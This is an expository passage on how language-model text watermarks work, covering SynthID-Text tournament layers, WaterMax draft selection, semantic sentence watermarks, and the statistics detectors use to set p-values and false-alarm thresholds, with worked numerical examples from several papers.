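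Dathathri and colleagues also tried scores spread evenly between 0 and 1. According to Omidi and colleagues, the winner's expected score is then (4 − C)/6, or 0.606 in the weather example. The gap between this and the unwatermarked average of 0.5 is smaller than with bits, but the scores also scatter less, so relative to the scatter the gap is about 15% larger. With bits, half of all matches between different tokens tie and are decided by a coin toss, whereas continuous scores almost never tie. Continuous scores therefore make a single layer stronger, but they have a drawback when there are several layers.

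### Why later layers add less

Layer one changes the distribution that layer two receives, on average making it more concentrated. With the bits above, it raises the probability of grey to 0.725, and with every bit reversed it would lower it to 0.275. These values average 0.50, the original probability, but their squares average 0.301, compared with 0.25 originally. The same happens to the other tokens, so C, the sum of the squared probabilities, rises on average even though each token's average probability stays the same.

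Dathathri and colleagues derived the expected value of C after one layer, in a theorem that Feng and colleagues restate. With fair bits it simplifies to

1.25C + 0.25C² − 0.5 × (sum of the cubed probabilities).

The cubes sum to 0.1555 in the weather example, so the expected C entering layer two is about 0.412. The mean g-value in layer two is therefore 0.647, compared with 0.659 in layer one. Repeating the calculation for all sixteen ways to assign layer one's bits gives an expected C of 0.455 entering layer three and a mean g-value of 0.636 there. For an individual seed, C can fall from one layer to the next. In the worked example, it rises from 0.365 to 0.554 after layer one, drops to 0.464 when layer two favours overcast, and ends at 0.692.

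With continuous scores, the same theorem gives an expected C of 0.448 entering layer two. Layer one provides more evidence with continuous scores than with bits, but the later layers can then add less.

Chen and colleagues showed that this decline extends to any distortion-free watermark that works in layers. Each layer leaves the average distribution unchanged but makes the individual distributions more concentrated, so the expected entropy cannot increase. They also proved that the expected share of 1s cannot rise from layer to layer in SynthID-Text and two other layered schemes.

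Even so, extra layers help detection at first, because they reduce random scatter. An unrelated token's mean g-value has a standard deviation of 0.5 with one layer, 0.29 with three and 0.09 with thirty. In the weather example, one layer gives an average gap of 0.159, or about 0.32 standard deviations. Three layers give a slightly smaller gap of 0.147, but this is 0.51 standard deviations. The number of tokens needed for detection varies with the inverse square of the gap measured in standard deviations, so a watermark with one layer would need about 2.6 times as many tokens as one with three.

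Under a score that counts all layers equally, adding a layer helps only while its gap is more than about half the average gap of the layers before it. After that, the new bits add more noise than signal. Omidi and colleagues proved that under this plain mean, the true positive rate rises with the number of layers and then falls, eventually to the false positive rate. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) explains that scores that give early layers more weight suffer less from this dilution. Under the Bayesian score, which weights each bit by a value learned from sample texts, Omidi and colleagues found that extra layers never reduce the detection rate but eventually stop improving it.

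The best number of layers also depends on how certain the model is. When one token has a probability of 0.95 and another has 0.05, the gap in layer one is only 0.024, but it shrinks by about 2% in layer two, compared with 7% in the weather example. When the model is confident, the signal is weak but shrinks slowly from layer to layer, so factual answers may benefit from more layers than open-ended prose.

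Dathathri and colleagues chose 30 layers as the general setting for their experiments after noting that detectability does not keep increasing with depth, but no formula yields exactly that number. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* (2024), which announced a public version of the software, recommends 20 to 30 keys for computing the g-values. Chen and colleagues' tests suggest that extra layers improve detection little by that point. They tested passages of 250 tokens, using a plain count of 1s and a false positive rate of 0.01%. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the true positive rate was 88.2% with 20 layers, 88.6% with 25 and 88.4% with 30. For Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, it fell from 85.5% with 25 layers to 83.2% with 30.

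Feng and colleagues split the room for choice between two watermarks. They assign some of their 30 layers to a durable watermark, which survives editing, and the rest to a fragile one, which editing destroys. Finding only the durable watermark in a text therefore suggests tampering. On news text from Llama-3.2-1B, an equal split identified 82.0% of paraphrased texts as watermarked and flagged 99.4% of texts in which another model had reversed the sentiment. A four-to-one split in favor of the durable watermark raised the first figure to 92.4% and lowered the second to 97.2%.

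### Why each match has two competitors

A tournament with two competitors per match is distortion-free, whatever distribution the g-values have. If the two candidates are the same token, that token wins. If they are different tokens, x and y, then x is as likely as y to have the higher score when averaged over seeds, and a coin toss splits the ties evenly. Token x therefore wins every match against itself and half its matches against other tokens:

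p(x)² + ½ × 2p(x)(1 − p(x)) = p(x).

The result extends to any number of layers because each layer has its own independent bits. Averaging over the last layer's bits restores the distribution that entered that layer, and repeating this for each earlier layer leads back to the model's own probabilities. This guarantee covers one token with a fresh seed. To extend it to a whole response, Dathathri and colleagues draw the next token without the watermark whenever the same four preceding tokens have already supplied a seed in that response.

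With more than two competitors the argument fails, because copies of a token share one score. Suppose scores are continuous and the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. In a match of three, most groups that contain both tokens have two copies of the common one and one of the rare one. A fair draw from such a group would pick the rare token a third of the time, but it has the higher score half the time because only two scores are compared.

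In general, with N competitors, the rare token wins whenever it fills every place and half the time when both tokens are present:

0.1^N + ½ × (1 − 0.9^N − 0.1^N).

| Competitors per match | Chance that the rare token wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 0.136 |
| 8 | 0.285 |
| Very many | 0.500 |

With very many competitors, both tokens are almost always present and the model's probabilities no longer matter. Bits distort the probabilities less than continuous scores, because the program breaks ties by choosing at random among the tied copies, and the common token has more copies. With bits, eight competitors would raise the rare token's probability to about 0.19.

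Additional competitors distort the token distribution but strengthen the watermark. Dathathri and colleagues proved that, in a single layer, each additional competitor shifts the winner's g-values upward unless the model is certain of the next token. In the weather example, using three competitors raises the mean g-value in layer one from 0.659 to 0.738. Averaged over seeds, it also lowers the probability of grey from 0.50 to 0.483 and raises that of cloudy from 0.05 to 0.054. This change is small for one layer but accumulates over many.

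Dathathri and colleagues call this the distortionary setting and offer it for cases where detection matters more than a small loss of quality. They compared it with the green list on 200-token answers from Gemma 7B-IT at temperature 0.7. Because both methods have adjustable strength, the team compared detection rates at equal effects on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a language model. The distortionary tournament detected substantially more watermarked texts.

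Google's Gemini chatbots use the two-competitor version, which Google first tried in a live test with users. Anthropic has not specified the number of layers or competitors in Claude's version. Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, which is consistent with two competitors, since using more would also change the average probabilities.

### Weaker layers that make a stronger watermark

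If every layer uses up some of the room for choice, making each layer as strong as possible may not be the best policy. Chen and colleagues tested this by mixing the output of each layer with its input. In their version of the tournament, the rule becomes

new p(x) = p(x) × (1 + λ(g(x) − r)),

where λ is a strength between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 this is the ordinary tournament. At λ = 0.8, it is equivalent to settling a fifth of all matches, chosen at random, by a coin toss whatever the g-values are. The mixture remains distortion-free, because both of its ingredients have the model's distribution on average.

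Weakening a layer can help because its signal is proportional to λ, while the expected rise in C is proportional to λ². A layer with λ = 0.8 keeps 80% of its signal but raises C by only 64% as much on average, which leaves more room for choice in later layers. In the weather example, setting λ to 0.8 in layer one lowers that layer's mean g-value from 0.659 to 0.627 and the expected C entering layer two from 0.412 to 0.395. The weaker version has less signal after layer one and can make up the difference only in later layers.

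Chen and colleagues compared the two strengths with 30 layers. The smaller models continued web text from the C4 collection, and Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote 96 stories. The table gives the true positive rate at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

| Model and length | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, 150 tokens | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Llama 3B, 250 tokens | 88.4% | 90.5% |
| Mistral 7B, 150 tokens | 58.8% | 64.3% |
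| Mistral 7B, 250 tokens | 83.2% | 87.4% |
| Llama 70B, 150 tokens | 37% | 41% |
| Llama 70B, 250 tokens | 58% | 65% |

The weaker layers did better in every row, and the median p-value for 150 tokens from the 3B model fell from 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁸. The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. When Chen and colleagues repeated the 150-token test on the 3B model with five random seeds, the average rose from 68.0% to 71.0%. That is about half the gain in the table, though they still report it as statistically significant. With only 96 stories, the 70B model's four-point gain at 150 tokens amounts to about four texts.

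The results at different layer counts support their explanation. On Mistral with 25 layers, the full-strength version scored 85.5% and the weaker one 85.3%. With 30 layers, the full-strength version fell to 83.2% and the weaker one rose to 87.4%. Detection was generally best at a strength of around 0.8. Weakening the individual layers also helped in the two other layered watermarks that Chen and colleagues tested.

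Their detector counted a 1 in layer thirty as heavily as a 1 in layer one, which favours a method that spreads its signal evenly. Dathathri and colleagues' weighted and Bayesian scores give less weight to later layers, so some of the advantage might disappear with those detectors. Still, the change to the sampler only adds one constant to the formula, and it leaves the average distribution unchanged.

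## How does choosing among drafts by a hidden variable leave a mark?

WaterMax generates several ordinary drafts and keeps the one with the highest keyed score. Giboulot and Furon started with a detector and then designed the generator to perform as well as possible with it.

A keyed random generator gives each token a number from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The number depends on the secret key, the token and the few tokens before it. The hidden variable is the sum of these numbers over a text's L tokens, divided by √L. In a text unrelated to the key, the sum has mean 0 and standard deviation √L, so the hidden variable follows the standard normal distribution at any length. A token's alignment cost is its number with the sign reversed.

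Suppose the model writes three four-word drafts after "The weather today is cold and", and each word is one token.

| Draft | Keyed numbers | Total | Score (total / √4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey with light rain | 0.3, −1.1, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| overcast but mostly dry | 1.2, 0.5, −0.3, 0.9 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| grey until late afternoon | 0.3, −0.6, −0.2, 0.1 | −0.4 | −0.20 |

The program keeps "overcast but mostly dry". Unrelated text scores 1.15 or higher about one time in eight, so this passage alone is very weak evidence. "Grey" has the same number in both drafts that contain it, because the key and the preceding words are the same.

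### Why one choice per text is too few

The simplest version of the scheme writes n complete texts and keeps the best. If the detector's false positive rate is F, each draft has a chance F of crossing the threshold by luck, and the detector catches the chosen text if at least one draft does. For independent drafts, the true positive rate is

1 − (1 − F)ⁿ.

With eight drafts and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector catches 7.7% of marked texts. At Giboulot and Furon's false positive rate of one in a million, catching 96% would take more than three million drafts per text. Longer texts do not help, because the program still makes only one choice per text.

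Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir (2026) prove in *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* that any method that picks one of n independent, unmodified outputs, whatever score it uses, has a true positive rate of at most n times its false positive rate. The detector can flag the chosen output only if it would flag at least one of the n, and each of them is ordinary model output, which it flags at the false positive rate. Their own watermark selects among complete images, so this limit applies to it, and they pool the evidence from several images by the same source. With 32 candidates per image and a false positive rate of 20%, they detected the watermark in 92.0% of single images and in every batch of ten.

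WaterMax instead combines evidence from within one text. It divides the text into N chunks of equal length, writes n drafts of the first chunk, keeps one, and continues from it. Ten chunks with eight drafts each allow more than a billion possible texts, too many to generate. Giboulot and Furon's general search therefore keeps the m best partial texts after each chunk and writes n continuations of each. This can miss the best complete text, because a partial text with a mediocre score may have an excellent continuation.

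In practice, m is set to 1, so the program keeps only the highest-scoring draft of each chunk and can show it to the user as soon as it is chosen. The model generates as many tokens as it would for n complete texts, but the program makes N choices instead of one.

### How the evidence grows

If the drafts' scores are independent, each chunk's score is the largest of n draws from the standard normal distribution. The mean of the largest draw has no simple formula, but Giboulot and Furon list computed values of 0.56 for two drafts, 1.03 for four, 1.42 for eight and 1.54 for ten.

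Let e(n) be this mean and ℓ the number of tokens per chunk. A chunk's keyed numbers then add up to √ℓ × e(n) on average, and those of N chunks to N√ℓ × e(n). The whole text has Nℓ tokens, so its score is this total divided by √(Nℓ):

average score = √N × e(n).

Chunk length cancels out of the average score. For 100 tokens split into ten chunks, with eight drafts per chunk, the average score is √10 × 1.42, or about 4.5. An unrelated text has about a 3 in a million chance of scoring that high.

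Individual texts vary around that average. The largest of eight draws has a variance of 0.37, so the score of a watermarked text has a standard deviation of about 0.6. Most texts in the example would score between 3.9 and 5.1, with p-values from about 5 in 100,000 down to 2 in 10 million. Giboulot and Furon combine the mean and the variance, written v(n), into a formula for the true positive rate:

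Φ((Φ⁻¹(F) + √N × e(n)) / √v(n)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is below x, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it. The table applies the formula to 100 tokens with eight drafts per chunk, except that the first row uses the exact expression for a single choice. The model writes 800 tokens in every row.

| Chunks | Average score | p-value at that score | Caught at 1% FPR | Caught at one-in-a-million FPR |
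|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 0.0008% |
| 5 | 3.18 | 0.0007 | 92% | under 1% |
| 10 | 4.50 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | over 99.9% | 34% |
| 20 | 6.37 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | nearly 100% | over 99% |

Adding chunks strengthens the watermark much faster than adding drafts. Doubling the average score takes either four times as many chunks or well over 200 drafts per chunk instead of eight. Making chunks as short as possible may not help as much as the formula implies, because the formula assumes independent drafts, and very short drafts are often identical.

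A detector that knows where each chunk begins can use a more powerful test than adding up all the numbers. It computes a p-value for each chunk and adds up −log(1 − p). For unrelated text, each term is exponential with mean 1, as in exponential-minimum sampling. For a watermarked chunk the mean is 1/n, exactly as if exponential-minimum sampling had chosen among n equally likely tokens. With nine chunks of about 57 tokens and 15 drafts of each, Giboulot and Furon calculate that this detector catches 96% of texts at a false positive rate of one in a million. Generating the drafts takes as much work as writing 15 complete texts, compared with the three million needed for a single choice. But inserting or deleting a word shifts the chunk boundaries, so they recommend the plain sum of the numbers for text that someone may have edited.

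A different distribution of keyed numbers can give the same power without the boundaries. In *A Watermark for Black-Box Language Models*, Bahri and Wieting (2024) describe a scheme close to WaterMax in which the token numbers can follow a gamma distribution, chosen so that each chunk's total is exponential. The plain sum is then also the best test. They calculate that with two chunks of 50 tokens and 64 drafts of each, the detector would catch 99.9% of watermarked texts at a false positive rate of 1%. With a single choice among 64 drafts, it could catch at most 64%. The calculation assumes that no token sequence occurs in more than one draft.

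### When sequences repeat and drafts agree

If a phrase repeated within a text, it would receive the same keyed numbers each time, and the detector would count one coincidence as several. WaterMax therefore keeps a list of the sequences of h consecutive tokens it has already scored and skips any that recur. The generator and the detector both do this, so they compute the same score. Giboulot and Furon checked the false positive rate on 100,000 Wikipedia articles with ten keys, and it matched the theory for every window length h they tried.

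Repetition across drafts weakens the watermark but doesn't change the false positive rate. If a model is asked "Who are you?", it will begin most drafts with "I am", and those words have the same numbers in each draft. If all eight drafts are identical, choosing among them has no effect, and the chunk scores like unmarked text.

Longer drafts make duplicates rarer. If every step had the weather example's collision probability of 0.365, two ten-token drafts would be identical with probability 0.365¹⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. But if one token had probability 0.95 and another 0.05 at every step, two drafts would be identical 37% of the time, and eight drafts would contain about four different texts on average. Even if those four had independent scores, the expected best score would be 1.03, compared with 1.42 for eight independent scores. But the four texts would share many of their numbers, so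 the gain would be even smaller.

The window length h affects how many keyed numbers two drafts share. If the drafts differ by one token, that token and the next h − 1 have different numbers, even if the later tokens are the same. A longer window therefore makes more numbers differ for each change in wording, which helps WaterMax on predictable text. But an editor who changes one token also destroys up to h of the original numbers. Giboulot and Furon found h = 2 too weak and settled on 6.

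The beginning of a chunk remains a weak spot, because all its drafts follow the same earlier text. To make the drafts differ, Giboulot and Furon generate the first b tokens by beam search, which keeps the most probable word sequences it finds. Here it returns n different openings. A small b makes the drafts differ sooner but can force the search to use unlikely words. They use b = 6 when they want almost no loss of quality, and b = 4 when a small loss is acceptable.

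The paper's description of WaterMax as leaving the sampling method intact fits only the basic scheme. The added beam search is deterministic and replaces ordinary sampling at the start of each chunk. In the main experiments each chunk has 16 tokens, so with b = 6, beam search generates more than a third of the text.

### Detection in the experiments

Giboulot and Furon tested WaterMax on 296 writing tasks from Piet and colleagues' benchmark: 100 news articles, 100 book reports and 96 stories, each up to 256 tokens long. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, at temperatures from 0.8 to 1.2. They compared WaterMax, with 16 chunks and ten drafts per chunk, against Aaronson's exponential-minimum sampling and the green list at δ = 2 and δ = 3. All methods used a window of six tokens and a false positive rate of one in a million.

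For these settings the formula predicts a true positive rate of about 99%, and WaterMax's measured rate was close to 100% at every temperature. Exponential-minimum sampling came close to that rate only at high temperatures. The green list at δ = 3 detected far fewer watermarked texts than WaterMax and raised perplexity more.

They repeated the test on two other models. Llama-2-7B-chat was the most predictable of the three, with an average entropy per token of 0.25, compared with 0.45 for Llama-3 and 0.60 for Phi-3-mini. Both rival methods detected very few of the watermarked texts from Llama-2, while WaterMax still detected nearly all of them. Every method did well on Phi-3-mini, though WaterMax used 32 chunks there instead of 16.

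The results show that WaterMax can produce strong evidence where the token-by-token methods fail, on creative tasks of moderate length. They do not show that it works without entropy, because news articles and stories can begin and continue in many ways even when most individual words are predictable. The experiments included no short factual answers or code. WaterMax also generated about ten times as many tokens as the other methods in the comparison. Bahri and Wieting object that Giboulot and Furon's theory leaves out entropy. For their own scheme with one-token drafts, they prove a lower bound on detection that rises with the average entropy of the sampled candidates and becomes uninformative as that entropy approaches zero.

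### Does selection leave the model's distribution unchanged?

If all n drafts are different and have independent scores, choosing the highest-scoring one doesn't change the model's output distribution on average over keys. Each draft has a 1/n chance of the highest score, so the keyed choice is equivalent to picking one of the model's drafts at random.

Duplicate drafts invalidate the argument, as duplicates do in a tournament with more than two competitors, because copies share one score. Eight one-token drafts in the weather example might contain four copies of "grey", two of "overcast" and one each of "gloomy" and "cloudy". A random pick would choose "grey" half the time, but "grey" has the highest score only a quarter of the time, because each of the four different words gets one score.

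Giboulot and Furon acknowledge that WaterMax is exactly distortion-free only with two drafts. For larger n they call it almost distortion-free, because any particular chunk is usually very improbable. Their lower bound on a chunk's chance of appearing is exact if all the other drafts differ from one another:

(1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹ − pⁿ⁺¹) / ((n + 1)(1 − p)),

where p is the chunk's original probability. With eight drafts, a chunk with probability 0.01 appears with probability 0.0097, a negligible change. A stock opening with probability 0.50 falls to 0.22. The approximation is therefore good for open-ended prose and poor for formulaic passages.

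This analysis also does not cover the problem of near-duplicate drafts. If two of three drafts differ only in their last word, their scores are almost equal, so they count almost as a single draft, and the third is chosen nearly half the time instead of a third of the time. The analysis also describes beam search inaccurately, because it treats the different openings as random draws. Kodama and colleagues measured higher perplexity for WaterMax than for the other two methods, so the distortion may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

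Bahri and Wieting correct for exact duplicates by weighting. They convert each different draft's score to a number u between 0 and 1, then choose the draft with the largest value of

u^(m/c),

where c is the number of copies and m is here the total number of drafts. This is Aaronson's rule with c/m in place of the model's probability, so a draft with four copies out of eight wins half the time. Averaged over many sets of drafts, c/m equals the model's own probability. Yossef and colleagues use the same weighting for images that share a code.

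When drafts partly overlap, Bahri and Wieting assign each shared token sequence to one randomly chosen draft and delete it from the others. Their proof still assumes that the remaining numbers are independent. In their test on 20 prompts, this assumption held less well with short windows, because the same sequences recurred more often.

### From single tokens to sentences

If each draft is one token long, selection becomes a token-level watermark. Choosing between two drafts is a one-layer tournament, and nesting these choices, with a new key at each level, gives a tournament with several layers. With a very large number of weighted drafts, each token's share of the drafts, c/m, approaches the model's probability for that token, and the rule becomes exponential-minimum sampling. The three families therefore differ mainly in how many candidates they compare at once and how long the candidates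 are.

Bahri and Wieting varied both quantities with Mistral-7B-Instruct on 5,233 prompts. The texts ranged from 25 to 250 tokens. The table gives the area under the ROC curve as a percentage. This is the chance that a randomly chosen watermarked text scores higher than a randomly chosen unwatermarked one, so guessing would give 50.

| Tokens per draft | 4 drafts | 16 drafts | 32 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
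| 1 | 95.8 | 97.7 | 97.8 |
| 10 | 93.8 | 97.8 | 98.2 |
| 50 | 82.9 | 92.7 | 94.2 |

With 50-token drafts, a 250-token text allows at most five choices, so each choice must be among many drafts to compensate. With one-token drafts, going beyond 16 per choice adds almost nothing because extra draws mostly repeat the same few words, and even 1,024 drafts scored only 97.7. Choosing once among 32 single tokens also worked slightly better than five nested rounds of two, which scored 96.3. This result doesn't establish how SynthID-Text compares with exponential-minimum sampling, because SynthID-Text uses more layers and a different detector.

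An operator who can see the next-token distribution can draw any number of one-token drafts from it without running the model again. Longer drafts require more model output, but even a customer who receives only finished text can use them.

Some methods keep the first candidate that passes a test instead of the best of a fixed number. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues resample a block of tokens until its hash gives a required bit, 0 or 1. About half of all blocks pass, so this takes two attempts on average. The bits form a digital signature, which only the model's operator can create but anyone can verify with a public key.

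This method needs enough entropy in every block. In a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous, the token after "Tyrannosaurus" is almost certainly "Rex". If "Rex" gives the wrong bit, resampling could continue indefinitely, so Fairoze and colleagues let the program accept a limited number of wrong bits, which an error-correcting code repairs at detection. In the same situation, WaterMax would keep a draft with a poor score.

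Other methods test the meaning of whole sentences, so the mark is more likely to survive a paraphrase. They use a language encoder to turn each candidate sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accept the sentence if those numbers fall in a permitted region. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Narrowing*, introduce one such method, HammingMark, and compare it with four earlier ones on web text. To find how often ordinary text passes each test, they sampled 300 ordinary continuations for each of 100 prompts and applied every test to them.

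| Method | Candidates per accepted sentence | Ordinary continuations that pass |
|---|---|---|
| HammingMark | 2.2 | 58% |
| SimMark | 8.1 | 34% |
| K-SemStamp | 13.3 | 13% |
| PMark | 64 | not applicable |
| SemStamp | 99.3 | 4% |

PMark has no pass rate because it draws a fixed pool of 64 sentences and selects one, as WaterMax does with chunks. If SemStamp's pass rate were a constant 4%, it would need about 25 candidates on average, but the measured average is 99.3. This is probably because the pass rate varies greatly between contexts, and the program makes most of its attempts in contexts where almost nothing passes.

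HammingMark needs few candidates because sentences that a model would probably write anyway tend to pass its test. It reduces the meaning of each sentence to eight bits and accepts a candidate if at least six match the previous sentence's bits, which permits 37 of the 256 possible codes. Neighbouring sentences are usually about related things, so their codes tend to be similar. When Sun and colleagues permitted 37 random codes instead, only 15% of continuations passed and the average number of candidates rose to 14.7.

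The same tendency makes each accepted sentence weaker evidence. If ordinary sentences passed independently 58% of the time, nine in a row would have to pass before the probability of such a run by chance fell below 1%. At a pass rate of 4%, two would be enough. Sentences close in meaning to the one before are also more likely to pass, whichever random code the operator uses, so averaging over keys does not restore the model's distribution.

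Sun and colleagues still detected 97% to 100% of unedited texts at a false positive rate of 1%. They had to set the threshold from samples of unwatermarked text, because coherent writing passes the test more often than it would by chance. WaterMax's scores have a known distribution on any text unrelated to the key, so its threshold can be set without such samples.

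## How do many small costs become a verdict on a text?

A detector adds up the alignment costs of a text's tokens and calculates how often unrelated text of the same length would have a total at least as low. The calculation is simplest when nobody has edited the text and the detector has the right key.

Kodama and colleagues give a recipe that works for any mark module. It starts from the distribution of a single token's cost in unrelated text. To get the distribution for two tokens, the program takes each possible total and adds up the probabilities of all pairs of costs that produce it. Each repetition of this operation, called convolution, adds one more token, until the program has the distribution of the total for the whole text, which gives the p-value. If the detector tries several keys for each token, the recipe starts from the distribution of the lowest of their costs instead. With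 a single key, all three families lead to textbook distributions, so the p-value has a formula.

### Three totals and their p-values

For exponential-minimum sampling, each cost in unrelated text is exponential with mean 1, and the sum of T such costs follows the Gamma distribution with shape T. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, used this fact to replace the approximate tests of earlier work. The p-value of a total s is

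1 − e^(−s) × (1 + s + s²/2! + … + s^(T−1)/(T−1)!).

For one token, the p-value reduces to 1 − e^(−s), which equals 1 − u. "Gloomy" has a keyed number of 0.90, so its p-value on its own is 0.10.

For tournament sampling with m layers, the detector has mT bits, each a fair coin toss in unrelated text. The number of 1s then follows a binomial distribution, and the p-value is the probability of getting at least as many 1s as observed. For WaterMax, whose score follows the standard normal distribution, a total cost of s has the p-value Φ(s/√T).

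The table applies these formulas to 100 tokens. In the first three rows every step is like the weather example, and the WaterMax row assumes ten chunks with eight independent drafts of each.

| Method and statistic | Unrelated text | Average with watermark | p-value at that average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential-minimum, sum of −log u | 100 ± 10 | 36.5 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Tournament, one layer, number of 1s | 50 ± 5 | 66 | 0.0009 |
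| Tournament, three layers, number of 1s | 150 ± 8.7 | 194 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| WaterMax, total cost | 0 ± 10 | −45 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |

With one tournament layer, the average count is 3.2 standard deviations above 50. The rows are not a ranking of the methods, because SynthID-Text normally uses 30 layers and WaterMax can use more drafts.

An operator can also work backwards from an acceptable false positive rate to a threshold. At 1%, a detector for exponential-minimum sampling would flag any 100-token text with a total below 78.2. For the mean of tournament bits, Omidi and colleagues give the threshold

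1/2 + z/(2√(mT)),

where z is 2.33 for a false positive rate of 1%. With 100 tokens and 30 layers, a text needs only 52.1% ones to cross it.

Detection is harder on real text than in the table's cases, because real text mixes open choices with many positions where the model is certain, and those positions add noise but no evidence. Suppose 100 weather-like steps are scattered among 300 others that each allow only one token. The average total is 336.5, against 400 for unrelated text, and the p-value rises from 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the 100 steps alone to about 0.0004. The alternative score log(1 − u) handles this mixture better, giving about 0.000015, but it still loses most of the evidence in the 100 useful tokens.

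### Why the exact distribution matters

Earlier detectors often used a z-test, which measures how many standard deviations the total is from its expected value and takes the p-value from the normal curve. This works near the middle of the distribution but can fail in the tails, where detectors operate. With the score −log u, the normal curve greatly understates the evidence, giving the total of 36.5 a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. With log(1 − u), which Aaronson and most later experimenters use, it overstates the evidence. At 100 tokens, a threshold that should give one false alarm in a million according to the normal curve would give about 14 in a million.

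Fernandez and colleagues measured false alarms on 100,000 passages from multilingual Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long, with ten keys. Previous studies had used only about 500 texts, too few to measure rare errors. The z-tests for both exponential-minimum sampling and the green list raised far more false alarms than they should have. Using the exact distributions instead reduced the excess but did not remove it, because the Wikipedia passages violated another assumption.

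### When phrases repeat

All these formulas assume that the costs in unrelated text are independent. Repeated phrases break this assumption for all three families because the keyed numbers repeat along with the phrases.

Suppose an unrelated text of 100 tokens contains a token with a keyed number of 0.99, which happens by chance once in 100 tokens. If that token occurs 40 times after the same words, those occurrences add only 0.4 to the total cost. The other 60 tokens add about 60, and the Gamma formula gives the total of 60.4 a p-value of about 2 in a million. Fernandez and colleagues found a more extreme case in an unwatermarked Wikipedia passage about a genus of insects. A long run of line breaks followed the opening sentence, and the green-list test gave the passage a p-value of 10⁻²¹.

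The remedy is to score each repeated sequence once, as WaterMax does. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended this in their original paper, adding that it can improve detection because repeated phrases are usually predictable and carry little of the watermark. Fernandez and colleagues compared two versions. One skips a token if the preceding words have already supplied a seed in the text, and the other skips it only if the same token has already followed the same words. The second version keeps more tokens and so detects more watermarked texts. It also restores independence, because different tokens have independent keyed numbers even when they share a seed. Combined with the exact distributions, it made the measured false positive rate agree with the theory at every window length except zero, where all tokens share one seed and false positives remained slightly too frequent.

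Removing repeats within a text does not address phrases that recur across texts. Under a fixed key, a common phrase receives the same numbers in every document that contains it. If those numbers are high, ordinary documents will score too high as a group. The false positive rate is still correct on average over random keys, but an operator uses only one or a few keys. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* therefore tried 50 keys for each combination of watermark and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), kept the key whose p-values on unwatermarked text were closest to uniform, and then checked that key's false positive rate on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents.

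### Weighting the layers of a tournament

A plain sum gives every cost the same influence, although some positions and layers carry much more evidence than others. In SynthID-Text, the signal weakens from layer to layer. If the first ten of 30 layers carried equal signal and the rest carried none, a plain mean over all 30 would need three times as many tokens as a mean over those ten.

A layer-weighted mean multiplies each bit by a weight that falls from the first layer to the last. In unrelated text the bits are still fair coin tosses, so each token's weighted total has a mean of half the sum of the weights and a variance of a quarter of the sum of their squares. The detector can therefore calculate a p-value without training. Weights matter more with 30 layers than with three layers of the weather example, where the layers are almost equally strong and the best weights increase the gap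 only from 0.510 to 0.511 standard deviations per token.

The Bayesian score that Dathathri and colleagues introduced uses odds. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds that a text is watermarked by the ratio of its probability with the watermark to its probability without it. For one bit g, Omidi and colleagues write this ratio as

Ĉ + (0.5 + g)(1 − Ĉ),

where Ĉ is an estimate of the collision probability from training texts. With Ĉ at 0.365, each 1 multiplies the odds by 1.32 and each 0 multiplies them by 0.68. The 66 ones and 34 zeros in the one-layer example multiply them by about 183. If half of all submitted texts were watermarked, this one would then have a 99.5% probability of being watermarked. If only 1 in 100 were, the probability would be 65%.

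When Ĉ is 1, the ratio is 1 for either bit, so a layer with no signal left has no effect on the score. Extra layers therefore don't dilute the Bayesian score as they do the plain mean. The full version also adjusts to each token. The g-values can affect a match only if its two competitors are different tokens, and the detector estimates the chance of this from the token's bits in earlier layers. Several 0s suggest that the model had little choice, so the detector gives that token's later bits less weight.

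### Can a trained score guarantee its false-alarm rate?

The Bayesian score makes better use of the bits than a plain mean, and it outputs a probability that the text is watermarked, which is what most people checking a text want to know. But it needs training data and, according to Omidi and colleagues, much more computation.

In *TextSeal*, Sander, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared SynthID-Text with their own watermark, a version of exponential-minimum sampling developed at Meta. For the comparison they used a layer-weighted mean rather than a probability learned from examples, mainly because a learned probability does not guarantee a false positive rate. They argue that if a detector's output may support an accusation against a student or an author, the operator must be able to promise, say, no more than one false alarm in 10,000 documents. They also object that learned probabilities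 do not allow the usual statistical corrections when a detector tests many passages of one document.

The usual way to set a threshold for a trained score is to compute the score on unwatermarked texts. According to Omidi and colleagues, Dathathri and colleagues used ten thousand such texts in one of their main comparisons. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that many texts would produce about 100 false alarms, which is enough to check that rate but not a rate of one in a million.

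Setting the threshold by simulation would be better, and this weakens the objection. After training, the detector is a fixed function of the bits, and in unrelated text the bits are fair coin tosses whatever the language or topic. An operator could therefore run the detector on millions of sets of random bits and find the threshold for any false positive rate, provided that the detector skips repeated contexts. Omidi and colleagues derive a threshold of this kind from the mean and variance of the score in unrelated text. The simulation would also give p-values for individual passages.

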